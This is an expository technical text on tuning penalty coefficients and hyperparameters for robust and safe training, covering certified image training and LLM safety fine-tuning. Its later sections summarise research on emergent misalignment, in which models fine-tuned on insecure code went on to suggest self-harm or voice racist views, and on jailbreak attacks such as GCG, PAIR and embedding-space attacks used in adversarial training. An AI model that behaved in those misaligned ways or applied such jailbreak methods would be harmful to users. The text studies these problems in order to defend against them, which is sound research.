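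In reinforcement learning, rescaling scores can change how much a penalty counts. GRPO, a popular method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses how this step interferes with multipliers. Suppose reward and cost are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. If the algorithm combines them before rescaling, raising λ from 1 to 2 increases the weight on cost only from 0.71 to 0.89, and lowers the weight on reward from 0.71 to 0.45. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version that processes each score separately and then combines them. With separate rescaling, a cost whose standard deviation is only 0.1 gets ten times the weight set by λ.

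### Choosing the limit

A limit that means something outside training, such as a maximum error rate or memory size, is easier to discuss than a coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that are not negotiable and penalties for preferences. They add that a stated limit makes people more accountable. Anyone can check whether a model meets it, and relaxing it is a visible decision, whereas lowering a coefficient can look like routine tuning.

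In safety training the limit often has no such meaning. It applies to a cost model's score or the probability of a refusal, and someone still has to find out which value leads to acceptable behaviour. In the experiments by Hounie and colleagues, moving the limit on the average violation by 0.08 changed the share of harmless answers by 25 percentage points and the KL divergence more than tenfold. An engineer who doesn't know the right limit will have to train at several, which is a sweep over limits instead of coefficients. This sweep can at least reach points like B, if the method works on inward curves.

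The constrained loss may also be a poor measure of the property that people care about. In adversarial training, a limit on the average loss is not a limit on robust error, and the training attack may miss the worst perturbations. In Dai and colleagues' second and third rounds, the cost model classified only about 85% of answers correctly as safe or harmful. Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model scored one answer as clearly unsafe, although it only said that picking a lock without tools was unrealistic and suggested calling a locksmith. Training under a limit on that score would discourage harmless answers like this one, and could fail to discourage harmful answers that avoid suspicious words.

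Meeting the limit on training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data either, so the finished model still needs the statistical tests described earlier. Those tests should count failures, such as answers that people identify as harmful, rather than reuse the loss that training has already pushed below its limit.

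## Searching several hyperparameters at once

A hyperparameter is a setting that the engineer fixes before training, such as the penalty coefficient, the learning rate or the training radius. If a sweep varies only the penalty coefficient, the fixed values of the other settings may suit some coefficients better than others. The trade-off curve may then be lower than it could be, and the coefficient that looks best may not be the best one.

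### Why the best coefficient depends on other settings

The one-weight problem used earlier shows how the coefficient and the learning rate interact. Each step of gradient descent on θ² + β(θ − 1)² with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the solution by

1 − 2η(1 + β).

Training converges only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 1/(1 + β). With η = 0.2, the factor is 0.2 at β = 1, and training converges within a few steps. At β = 10 the factor is −3.4, and the weight moves further from the solution with each step. A sweep at η = 0.2 would therefore show β = 10 failing, although any learning rate below 0.09 would have worked.

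The schedule matters because most runs stop before they converge, so a coefficient that slows training needs more epochs. The radius changes how large the penalty is and how hard it is to reduce. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) settled on a weight for one robustness loss of 0.004 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

Tuning one setting at a time can miss the best combination. Suppose four runs would give these robust accuracies (the numbers are invented):

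| | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 45% | 44% |
| β = 6 | 43% | 49% |

An engineer who starts at β = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 finds that changing either setting alone makes the result worse, and so stops at 45%. Reaching 49% requires changing both at once.

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, measured an interaction of this kind. Robust training often starts with ordinary epochs and then switches to adversarial ones, and engineers usually keep the same learning rate, momentum and batch size throughout. They tested 19,208 configurations on three networks, which took about 50,000 GPU-hours. Allowing different values in the two phases raised the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560. Compared with the best combination with shared values, the best of these reduced clean error by 9% on average,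 or adversarial error by 5% when that was the error being minimised. These are relative reductions, so an adversarial error of 50% would fall to 47.5%. The abstract reports reductions of up to 80% and 43%, but those comparisons include first phases with poorly chosen settings.

### Grid search and random search

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting. With two settings, a nine-run grid covers only three values of each, while nine random runs cover nine. If the learning rate turns out to matter and the batch size doesn't, the grid has tested only three learning rates, each three times. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio made this argument for random search in 2012. The grid's disadvantage grows with the number of settings, because trying three values for each of 14 settings would take almost 4.8 million runs.

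The chance that at least one of n random runs lands in the best 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, however many hyperparameters are searched. It reaches 95% at 59 runs. But the best 5% may include models much worse than the best one, and random search doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. It also needs sensible ranges, with coefficients and learning rates drawn on a logarithmic scale for the same reasons as in a sweep.

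In an early study of joint tuning in adversarial training, *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied the training radius and the share of each batch that they replaced with attacked images. On average, that share has the same effect as the mixture weight λ. They trained models with 50 combinations of these settings, ten times each, on MNIST and on SVHN. On SVHN, robust accuracy had several peaks and fell sharply when both settings were high, which they attributed to a network too small to fit such strong attacks.

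They then looked for the most robust model whose clean accuracy stayed within a stated margin of the ordinary model's, which was 99.8% on MNIST and 99.3% on SVHN. The table shows what grid search found in 50 runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy budget | Share attacked | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0.86 | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 0.49 | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
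| SVHN | None | 0.48 | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 0.22 | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

With the budget, clean accuracy on SVHN rose by almost 15 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Both the share and the radius changed, so a sweep over the share with the radius fixed at 0.049 would not have tried this combination. The MNIST model scores 1.8 points below the ordinary model, which is slightly over its budget, perhaps because Duesterwald and colleagues tuned on validation images and the table shows test accuracy.

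Duesterwald and colleagues also compared grid and random search with the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. TPE usually found better settings in fewer runs, except at the very start, where random search did best. After about 50 runs, all three were close to their best. Grid search had the highest score then, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because its score came from one search and the others were averages over 40. The TPE search did not account for the budget, so they removed the models that broke it afterwards. When the budget was tight, this sometimes left no models.

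### Bayesian optimisation with two measures

Bayesian optimisation can search for a whole Pareto front instead of a single winner. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a few models with random settings and measure their clean and robust accuracy.
2. Fit a surrogate model to each measure. A surrogate, often a Gaussian process, predicts the result of an untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is.
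3. Use the surrogates to find the combination with the largest expected improvement to the front.
4. Train a model with that combination, add its results to the data and return to step 2.

Improvement is usually measured by hypervolume. With two metrics, this is the area of the plot that the front dominates, counted from a reference point that is worse than any result of interest. Suppose the reference point is (60, 30), with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second. A model at (80, 40) covers a rectangle of 20 × 10 = 200, and one at (75, 50) covers 15 × 20 = 300. The rectangles overlap in an area of 15 × 10 = 150, so together they cover 350. A third model at (78, 46) adds only the area the first two don't cover, which is a strip 3 wide and 6 high, or 18.

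The results aren't known in advance, so the optimiser weights each possible gain by its probability. A combination that is certain to give (78, 46) has an expected gain of 18. Another might have a 30% chance of giving (82, 48), a gain of 76, and otherwise gain nothing. Its expected gain is 0.3 × 76 = 22.8, so the optimiser tries the riskier combination next.

Hypervolume can also increase when we add a model that a weighted sum undervalues. In the earlier example with three models, no coefficient selected B because it lay on an inward curve between A and C. A, B and C have accuracies of (90, 40), (80, 48) and (70, 60), so B adds an area of 10 × 8 = 80 to that covered by the other two. However, training could produce B only if some setting other than the coefficient changed.

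The choice of reference point affects the search. A model at (81, 40) adds 10 to the area covered by the first two models when the reference is (60, 30), but 40 when it is (0, 0). The model at (78, 46) adds 18 either way. A distant reference therefore biases the optimiser towards extending the ends of the front instead of filling in the middle.

NSGA-II, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002, searches for a front without surrogates. It starts with a population of random combinations and ranks them in layers. The first layer is the Pareto front, the second is the front that remains when the first is removed, and so on. Within a layer, it ranks combinations higher if their results are far from their neighbours', which keeps the front spread out. It mixes and randomly alters the better combinations to produce new ones, then keeps the best of old and new. Zimmer and Karame chose their 100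 combinations of training settings this way, with a population of 20 over five generations. The first 20 were random, so earlier results could guide only the other 80. NSGA-II suits runs that need little compute and that an engineer can do in parallel, while Bayesian optimisation is usually the better choice when each run needs a lot of compute.

### Interval bound propagation and its weights

The most detailed evidence on joint search comes from certified training, which trains networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. Most current methods rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), which starts with the range of values each input can take within the ε-ball and calculates the range of outputs each layer can produce. For a layer that computes Wx + b, inputs with centre c and half-width r give outputs with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r. A ReLU replaces any negative end of the range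 with zero.

*CTBENCH* illustrates interval bound propagation (IBP) with the small network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. This proves that y is never negative. IBP is fast, but its bounds are often too loose. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, yet IBP gives it a range of −2 to 2.

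The verified loss is the ordinary loss calculated from the worst scores in these ranges. It is at least as high as the true worst-case loss, while the adversarial loss, from an attack that may miss something, is at most as high. Each method mixes or bounds these losses with a weight of its own:

- Plain IBP training minimises κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · verified loss, so a larger κ means less emphasis on robustness. The value of κ can change during ramp-up, the early epochs in which the training radius grows from zero.
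- CROWN-IBP also uses κ but calculates tighter bounds for the last layer.
- SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example. The box has a radius of τ · ε, so a smaller τ brings the loss closer to the adversarial loss.
- MTL-IBP minimises α · verified loss + (1 − α) · adversarial loss. This is the loss for which De Palma and colleagues used weights of 0.004 and 0.5.

*CTBENCH* found that newer methods led older ones partly because the older ones were poorly tuned. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the published certified accuracies were 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best newer methods in its comparison. After Mao, Balauca and Vechev, who built the benchmark, tuned every method and corrected batch-normalisation errors in earlier code, IBP reached 93.80% and the best newer method 93.95%, which cut the lead from 0.52 points to 0.15. But they tuned only for certified accuracy. On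 CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their MTL-IBP model had 1.2 points more certified accuracy than De Palma and colleagues' and 1.3 points less clean accuracy, so it may just be at a different point on the trade-off curve.

### A joint search over certified training

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared whole fronts instead. They tested the four methods on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255 and 8/255 and on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. For each method and benchmark, they ran Bayesian optimisation three times, with different seeds and 100 trials per run, and merged the three fronts. For MTL-IBP, they tuned 14 hyperparameters, including α, the learning rate, the length of ramp-up and the training radius. They restricted the search to useful models, which on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 meant those with at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy.

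Complete verification, which searches until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time, would have taken far too long for every trial. The search therefore used quick verifiers that prove fewer images robust. Complete verification, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, was used only for models on the resulting front. When several of these had almost the same scores, only one from the cluster was tested.

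The new fronts dominated the published results in nearly all cases. The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, and includes one model from each new front.

| Method and benchmark | Earlier paper | *CTBENCH* | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
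| SABR, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| MTL-IBP, Tiny ImageNet | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Kaulen and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best earlier result. Another model on its front matches the *CTBENCH* model's certified accuracy of 57.11% and has ten points more clean accuracy. At 8/255 the gains are smaller, and the *CTBENCH* model for MTL-IBP is slightly better on both measures than the one in the table. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen configurations with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points, so a difference of 0.1 points is not meaningful there. They also retrained published configurations in their own code and got similar results, so the gains are unlikely to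 have come from the code.

At 8/255, the joint front of all four methods includes the older IBP and CROWN-IBP, which are best at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP are best at high certified accuracy. One IBP model has 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy, while the most robust MTL-IBP model has 51.87% and 35.74%. At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP are on the joint front. A comparison of single models could easily have produced a different winner, depending on where along the front tuning stopped for each method.

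### How much the other settings add

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in predicted accuracy came from each setting. The trade-off weights α, τ and κ mattered a great deal, as did the training radius, the attack's radius and number of steps, and the lengths of warm-up (initial epochs of ordinary training) and ramp-up. Two MTL-IBP models at 8/255 have almost the same α (0.50 and 0.49), but one has 55.03% clean and 34.72% certified accuracy and the other has 51.87% and 35.74%. Most of that difference probably comes from settings other than α. Kaulen and colleagues also found that changing κ gradually, which the first IBP papers did but later work dropped, was important for the best trade-offs.

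A separate experiment compared joint search with an ordinary sweep. The sweep trained MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 20 values of α from 10⁻⁶ to 1, with every other setting fixed at De Palma and colleagues' values. Under a quick verifier, the joint search was better than the sweep in places at 2/255 and only competitive at 8/255. The joint search took 300 runs and the sweep took 20, but the sweep relied on settings that experts had already tuned by hand. An engineer who has such settings for the same data and network may gain little from a joint search, but has more reason to run one on a new problem.

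The search ranges may have limited some methods' results. The optimiser could choose α between 0.001 and 0.5. Both MTL-IBP models that Kaulen and colleagues list for Tiny ImageNet have an α of about 0.001, the bottom of the range, and one of the models at 8/255 has an α of 0.5, the top of the range. As in a one-dimensional sweep, a best value at the edge is a reason to extend the range.

The use of quick verifiers may also weaken the search. Across the models on each front, the rank correlation between certified accuracy under the quick and complete verifiers averaged 0.76, but it was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In that case, the search may have discarded models that would have ranked higher under complete verification. The correlation over all 300 trials is probably higher, because models on a front differ less than models in general. The choice of quick verifier also matters.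 De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP model at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 63.24% under complete verification, 51.35% under the better of two quick methods, and 0% under IBP alone.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took most of the computing time. The search took 237 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR, and complete verification took another 1,311 and 1,585 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced verification to 208 and 227 hours and left the fronts nearly unchanged. This made verification six to seven times faster, less than the tenfold speedup that Kaulen and colleagues mention. On Tiny ImageNet, the search took longer than verification (1,495 hours compared with 888 for SABR), and keeping the same fronts required a limit of 250 seconds. Reducing the number of trials is riskier. Going from 50 to 100 trials per seed increased the hypervolume by only 1%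 for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but by 9% for SABR on Tiny ImageNet.

### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set in their main study, as De Palma and colleagues had done, because this is common practice in certified training. To see how much this inflates results, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with 20% of the training images as a validation set. They report in the main text that tuning on the test set always gave a better front, but in the appendix they write "almost always" for 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

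Tuning on the test set inflates scores, but this experiment can't show by how much. Holding out 20% of the images leaves 40,000 for training instead of 50,000, which usually lowers accuracy too. Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the chosen configurations on all 50,000 images. If they didn't, the gap between the fronts reflects both the switch to selecting on held-out images and the smaller training set. The earlier formula gives an inflation of about 0.6 points in certified accuracy for the best of 300 equally good settings tested on the same 10,000 images, assuming their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

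In a cleaner but narrower check, De Palma and colleagues chose α from five values using held-out images, retrained on the full training set and then tested. At 2/255, for CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, tuning on held-out images gave the same α as tuning on the test set, 0.01. The retrained model had 79.95% clean and 63.70% certified accuracy, compared with 80.09% and 63.78% for the original. For MTL-IBP, tuning on held-out images gave an α of 0.007 instead of 0.004, and the retrained model had 0.85 points less clean accuracy and 0.09 points more certified accuracy than the original.

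This suggests that choosing α on the test set did little harm. But the other settings were still tuned on the test set, and a search over 14 settings offers far more opportunities for a configuration to score well by chance than a choice among five values. Retraining the validation-tuned configurations on all 50,000 images would show how much of the gap remains.

### Cheaper ways to draw the curve

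Searching with a faster form of training also saves computing time. Mendes and colleagues found that results from single-step adversarial training correlated well with those from multi-step training. Letting their optimiser use either method for each trial made the search up to 2.1 times faster. The configurations the search selects still need multi-step training, because single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting.

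An engineer can also avoid training a separate model for each coefficient. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) feeds the mixture weight λ into the network as an extra input and varies it during training. The user can then move along the trade-off curve by changing λ, without retraining. But one network has to serve every setting, and it may respond too weakly to changes in λ, as happened when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single language model on randomly chosen penalties.

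Weight interpolation needs two trained models, A and B, and mixes their weights:

θ = (1 − t) · θ_A + t · θ_B.

Each t between 0 and 1 gives a new model that needs testing but no training. In the one-weight problem, training without the penalty gives θ = 0, training on the penalty alone gives θ = 1, and the mixture at t is exactly the solution for β = t/(1 − t). This match is not guaranteed for large networks. If A and B started from different random weights, a model halfway between them may be worse than both, so the method is more promising when both are fine-tuned versions of the same model. Networks with batch normalisation also need their normalisation statistics recomputed for each mixture.

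Curves from either method are most useful for finding a promising region. The engineer can then train separate models there and check whether they do better.

### Wrong measures and a wider search

The result of a joint search depends on the metric it optimises. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255 in which different aims required different values of α. Tuning α for accuracy under attack could improve on plain single-step adversarial training (α = 0), but tuning it to tighten the IBP bounds could greatly reduce accuracy under attack.

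The wider the search, the more likely it is to select a model that a weak measure overrates. In Li and colleagues' experiments, β, the batch size, the learning rate and the seed all affected whether TRADES masked gradients, and a joint search may vary all of them. If the search ranks models by ten-step PGD, it will tend to move towards combinations for which PGD overestimates robustness, and 300 trials give it many more chances to find one than a sweep of seven. The same problem arises when a search ranks language models by their scores on alignment tests.

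Adding a second attack to the score, as Zimmer and Karame did, helps if the two attacks have different weaknesses. A practical way to do this in a penalty sweep is to run a short gradient-free attack such as Square alongside PGD in every trial and count an image as robust only if it survives both. The search can still exploit a weakness that the two attacks share, so the reserved attack remains necessary.

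## Penalty sweeps in the safety training of language models

A penalty sweep on a language model follows the same steps as one on an image classifier, but two accuracies are no longer enough to describe the result. A language model's answer can be fluent and harmful, or harmless and useless, so researchers usually report several measures for each coefficient:

- Task performance is the share of problems that the model solves.
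- Compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. XSTest, a common test of compliance, is designed to catch models that refuse too much.
- Coherence is whether the answers make sense.
- The rate of harmful or misaligned answers takes the place of robust error. If someone is attacking the model, researchers call it the attack success rate.

The scorer is often an AI judge. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

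Under this definition, an incoherent answer never counts as misaligned, so a method can lower the misalignment rate by making the model incoherent. One setting cut the rate from 4.01% to 0.72%, a reduction of 82%, but it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 19% to 55%. Among coherent answers alone, misalignment fell from about 5% to 1.6%, a reduction of 68%. A sweep that reported only the misalignment rate would have overstated the benefit of this setting.

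### A sweep against emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which misbehaviour learned from narrow training data spreads to unrelated situations. They trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then sometimes suggested self-harm or expressed racist views when asked about other things. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the bad examples can be too subtle to notice.

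Kaczér and colleagues tested defences that such a company could apply during training. They used the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four datasets of 6,000 subtly harmful answers each. One contained insecure code, and the others contained bad legal, medical and security advice. One defence was the KL penalty introduced at the start, with the original model as the reference and λ as the coefficient.

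They calculated the divergence on the same harmful examples the model was trained on. After training, they measured general misalignment with 24 open-ended prompts (eight questions in three formats) unrelated to the training data. They measured in-domain misalignment with 30 held-out questions from the same field as the training data. The table shows the sweep for two of the datasets.

| λ | Code, general | Code, in-domain | Legal, general | Legal, in-domain |
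|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.01% | 51.60% | 25.29% | 22.73% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 52.50% | 23.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.03 | 0.54% | 50.23% | 18.38% | 19.57% |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 25.69% | 2.96% | 9.20% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.46% | 0.04% | 0.63% |
| 1.0 | 0.04% | 5.68% | 0.17% | 0.07% |

The range is well chosen. It covers a factor of 100 in roughly equal steps, includes a run without the penalty, and extends to values where the model learns almost nothing from the data.

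Kaczér and colleagues treat a high in-domain rate as desirable because they use it to check whether the model can still learn what the training data teach. A penalty that blocked all learning would prevent emergent misalignment, but it would also make fine-tuning useless to customers. Kaczér and colleagues also regard narrow misbehaviour as relatively harmless compared with misbehaviour everywhere.

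A company that also doesn't want its model to give bad legal advice would read the second measure the opposite way and prefer the strong penalties, because λ = 0.3 and λ = 1.0 bring both rates on the Legal data below 1%. The in-domain rate is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the ability to learn, but ordinary tasks test that ability more directly.

### How the choice of 0.1 holds up

Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 because it reduced general misalignment by more than 90% while keeping some in-domain learning. On the Code data, λ = 0.03 is arguably better, because raising it to 0.1 lowers general misalignment by only 0.16 percentage points and halves in-domain learning. The Legal data need a stronger penalty, since λ = 0.03 leaves 18.38% of answers misaligned. A λ of 0.1 is also better for the Medical and Security data, where 0.03 leaves 10.25% and 13.79% of answers misaligned.

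A company can't run a new sweep for every customer's data, which is a good reason to choose one value for all four datasets. But on three of them, most of the change happens between 0.03 and 0.1, and the sweep tested no values in between. Testing two more, such as 0.05 and 0.07, might have revealed a setting that prevented nearly as much misalignment and kept more learning.

Whether λ = 0.1 meets the 90% criterion on the Legal data also depends on which of two reported results is used. In the sweep, this setting reduced misalignment from 25.29% to 2.96%, a reduction of 88%. The main results give 2.21% for the same setting, a reduction of 91%. If every dataset had to meet the criterion, the sweep result would have ruled out 0.1 and led to 0.3, at which the model learns very little, while the main result would have allowed 0.1. On average over the four datasets, λ = 0.1 meets the criterion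 with either figure.

Most of these scores come from single training runs, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Repeating the sweep would not have taken much compute. In a worked example, Kaczér and colleagues estimate that 100 fine-tuning runs of a similar size take about 80 GPU-hours. At that rate, repeating all 20 runs of the KL sweep with three new seeds would take about 48 GPU-hours, plus the time to score the answers.

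The choice of judge affects the criterion too. Rescoring some of the answers with GPT-4o did not change the ranking of the methods, but the absolute scores could shift. Such a shift is less likely to affect a rule that ranks settings than one that requires a 90% reduction.

#### Altered arithmetic and Faroese

Kaczér and colleagues invented a form of arithmetic in which the symbols change meaning, to test whether the penalty interferes with harmless tasks. Tier 0 is ordinary arithmetic. In tier 1, plus and times swap meanings, so "4 + 2" equals 8. Tiers 2 and 3 change the symbols in other ways. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

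| Training | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Without the penalty | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| With λ = 0.1 | 48.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

With the penalty, the model did better at ordinary arithmetic but did not learn the altered versions at all. The penalty made it keep the symbols' original meanings, which helped only when those meanings were correct.

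The formula alone doesn't explain why learning stopped so completely. Suppose that at some point in a calculation, the original model gives the old answer a probability of 0.999 and the new one 0.001. With λ = 0.1, the total loss for that choice is lowest when the new answer's probability is 0.91 or 0.97, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. Even at 0.91, the model would get ten such choices in a row right about 39% of the time.

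Training may stop well short of this minimum, but scores of zero suggest that the penalty's effective weight is greater than 0.1. This would happen if, for example, the code summed the divergence over all the words in an answer but averaged the ordinary loss. Anyone who copies a coefficient from a paper should therefore check how the code scales both terms.

Faroese reading questions, another unfamiliar task, gave the opposite result. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in training data, and the model answered none of the questions exactly right before training. Training without the penalty raised the score to 41.6%, and training with λ = 0.1 raised it to 44.6%. The standard deviation across five runs without the penalty was 0.7 points, so the penalty probably did no harm here and may have helped.

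The answers to these questions are passages from the text. The original model may already have been able to find them, in which case it would have needed to change less than to learn the altered arithmetic. Kaczér and colleagues say it is still an open question how much the penalty impedes realistic tasks. They tested the arithmetic only at λ = 0.1, so it is also unclear whether the model could have learned it at 0.03.

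#### Reinforcement learning

The same coefficient value can have a different effect when the loss changes. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. In this experiment they call the coefficient β.

| β | Accuracy, mean ± standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% ± 1.7 |
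| 0 | 90.7% ± 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 87.7% ± 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 78.3% ± 2.9 |
| 1.0 | 61.3% ± 2.4 |

At β = 1.0, the model ended up no better than before training. The smaller drop at β = 0.1 could be due to chance. The paper gives the test size as 1,319 problems in one place and 100 in another, but all the accuracies are consistent with 100 problems and three seeds. With so few problems, a three-point difference is weak evidence.

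This experiment measured only how much the penalty slows learning. The problems were harmless, and nobody tested whether the trained models had become misaligned, so it can't show which β gives the best balance.

Another defence, preventive steering, failed more clearly when it was applied to reinforcement learning. It adds a vector associated with "evil" behaviour to the model's internal activations during training, so that fitting bad examples doesn't require the weights to move in that direction. In ordinary fine-tuning, a strength of 5 nearly eliminated general misalignment on the Code and Medical data. In reinforcement learning, the same strength lowered accuracy to 38.3%, far below that of the untrained model.

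### Comparing methods along whole curves

Each method so far has used one chosen coefficient. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) instead compare methods over a range of settings in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They train models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

Searching for jailbreaks word by word takes a lot of compute. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the attacker instead alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. These can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on images. The model then learns to refuse despite the changes. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues add a KL penalty:

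adversarial loss + λ · KL( original model ‖ new model ), measured on harmless conversations

Here the penalty is meant to preserve helpfulness, so raising λ should make the model more compliant and less robust. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a larger λ made the model safer. Both penalties discourage drift from the original model, but this one applies to harmless examples, while the emergent misalignment penalty applies to harmful training examples. A reader who sees only "KL coefficient of 0.1" therefore can't tell whether a larger value would make the model safer or more compliant.

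Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), also changes the training prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to write prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. For each type of harmful request, they generate 1,000 prompts and keep the 16 that work best on the model they want to protect. They then apply CAT to those prompts.

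The trade-off curves for Llama3-8B come from varying λ and the number of attack steps during training. Each curve plots robustness, measured as the share of requests on which an attack failed, against compliance on XSTest. DAT's curve was above those of the earlier methods throughout. Even at compliance close to the original model's, DAT was about as robust as the earlier methods were at lower compliance.

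Curves make a comparison fairer because a method can't score better just by refusing more often. In the main results, a CAT model and a DAT model happen to have the same compliance, 46.4%, so they can be compared directly. The attack used for the curves succeeded on 88% of requests against the CAT model and 32% against the DAT model. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the figures are 92% and 14%, but DAT's compliance is eight points lower, so some of its advantage may come from refusing more.

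The choice of attack favours DAT, however. The attack behind the curves, called inpainting, creates prompts with the same diffusion technique that DAT uses to create its training data. The harmful requests in training and testing come from different collections, but the style of attack is familiar to the DAT model. On Llama3-8B, the other four attacks show no consistent advantage:

| Attack | CAT, success rate | DAT, success rate |
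|---|---|---|
| GCG, which optimises a string of extra words | 4% | 8% |
| PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt | 13% | 8% |
| Best-of-N, which tries many random variations | 0% | 0% |
| Repeating the original request | 0% | 2% |
| Inpainting | 88% | 32% |

Training on inpainting prompts closes a large gap left by earlier methods. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT beat CAT on four of the five attacks, which suggests that DAT may improve the trade-off more generally. A second set of curves, for an attack unlike the training data, would test this.

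Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues tuned all settings on CAT and reused them for their own method, DAT. This puts DAT at a disadvantage, which makes its better results more convincing. They also matched compliance when testing which training prompts matter. Training on the 16 best prompts per request gave 78% robustness to inpainting, compared with 39% for the 16 worst.

### What a flat sweep can mean

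Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, added a penalty to CAT and found that its coefficient seemed to make little difference. The penalty applies to the embedding matrix, the table that holds every word's embedding. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. In a simplified model, they proved an upper bound on the error under attack that suggests avoiding both very large and very small singular values. Their method, ER-CAT, therefore minimises

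CAT loss + β · sum of squared differences between the singular values and their mean.

The sweep covered six values of β on two models. The win rate in the table is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's, adjusted for length. The attack is GCG.

| β | Vicuna-7B, win rate | Vicuna-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, win rate | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
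| 0.2 | 59.0% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.4 | 57.2% | 12.0% | 74.5% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 65.1% | 16.4% | 74.1% | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 70.3% | 30.0% | 65.9% | 14.2% |
| 0.8 | 68.3% | 17.0% | 68.7% | 14.6% |
| 1.0 | 59.7% | 16.2% | 72.2% | 18.8% |

Fu and Wang conclude that β has little effect. For Vicuna, "no clear trend" would be more accurate, since attack success ranges from 12% to 30% across the sweep. The model trained at β = 0.6 has both the highest win rate and the highest attack success, and a second attack, BEAST, also succeeded most often on it. That model may simply have moved along the trade-off curve towards helpfulness. Only repeating the training with new seeds could show whether β = 0.6 caused this.

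Some of the measurements also need checking. For Qwen at β = 0.5, BEAST succeeds 10.4% of the time in the sweep but 15.4% in the main results. This five-point difference is more than half of the sweep's whole range, 10.4% to 18.4%.

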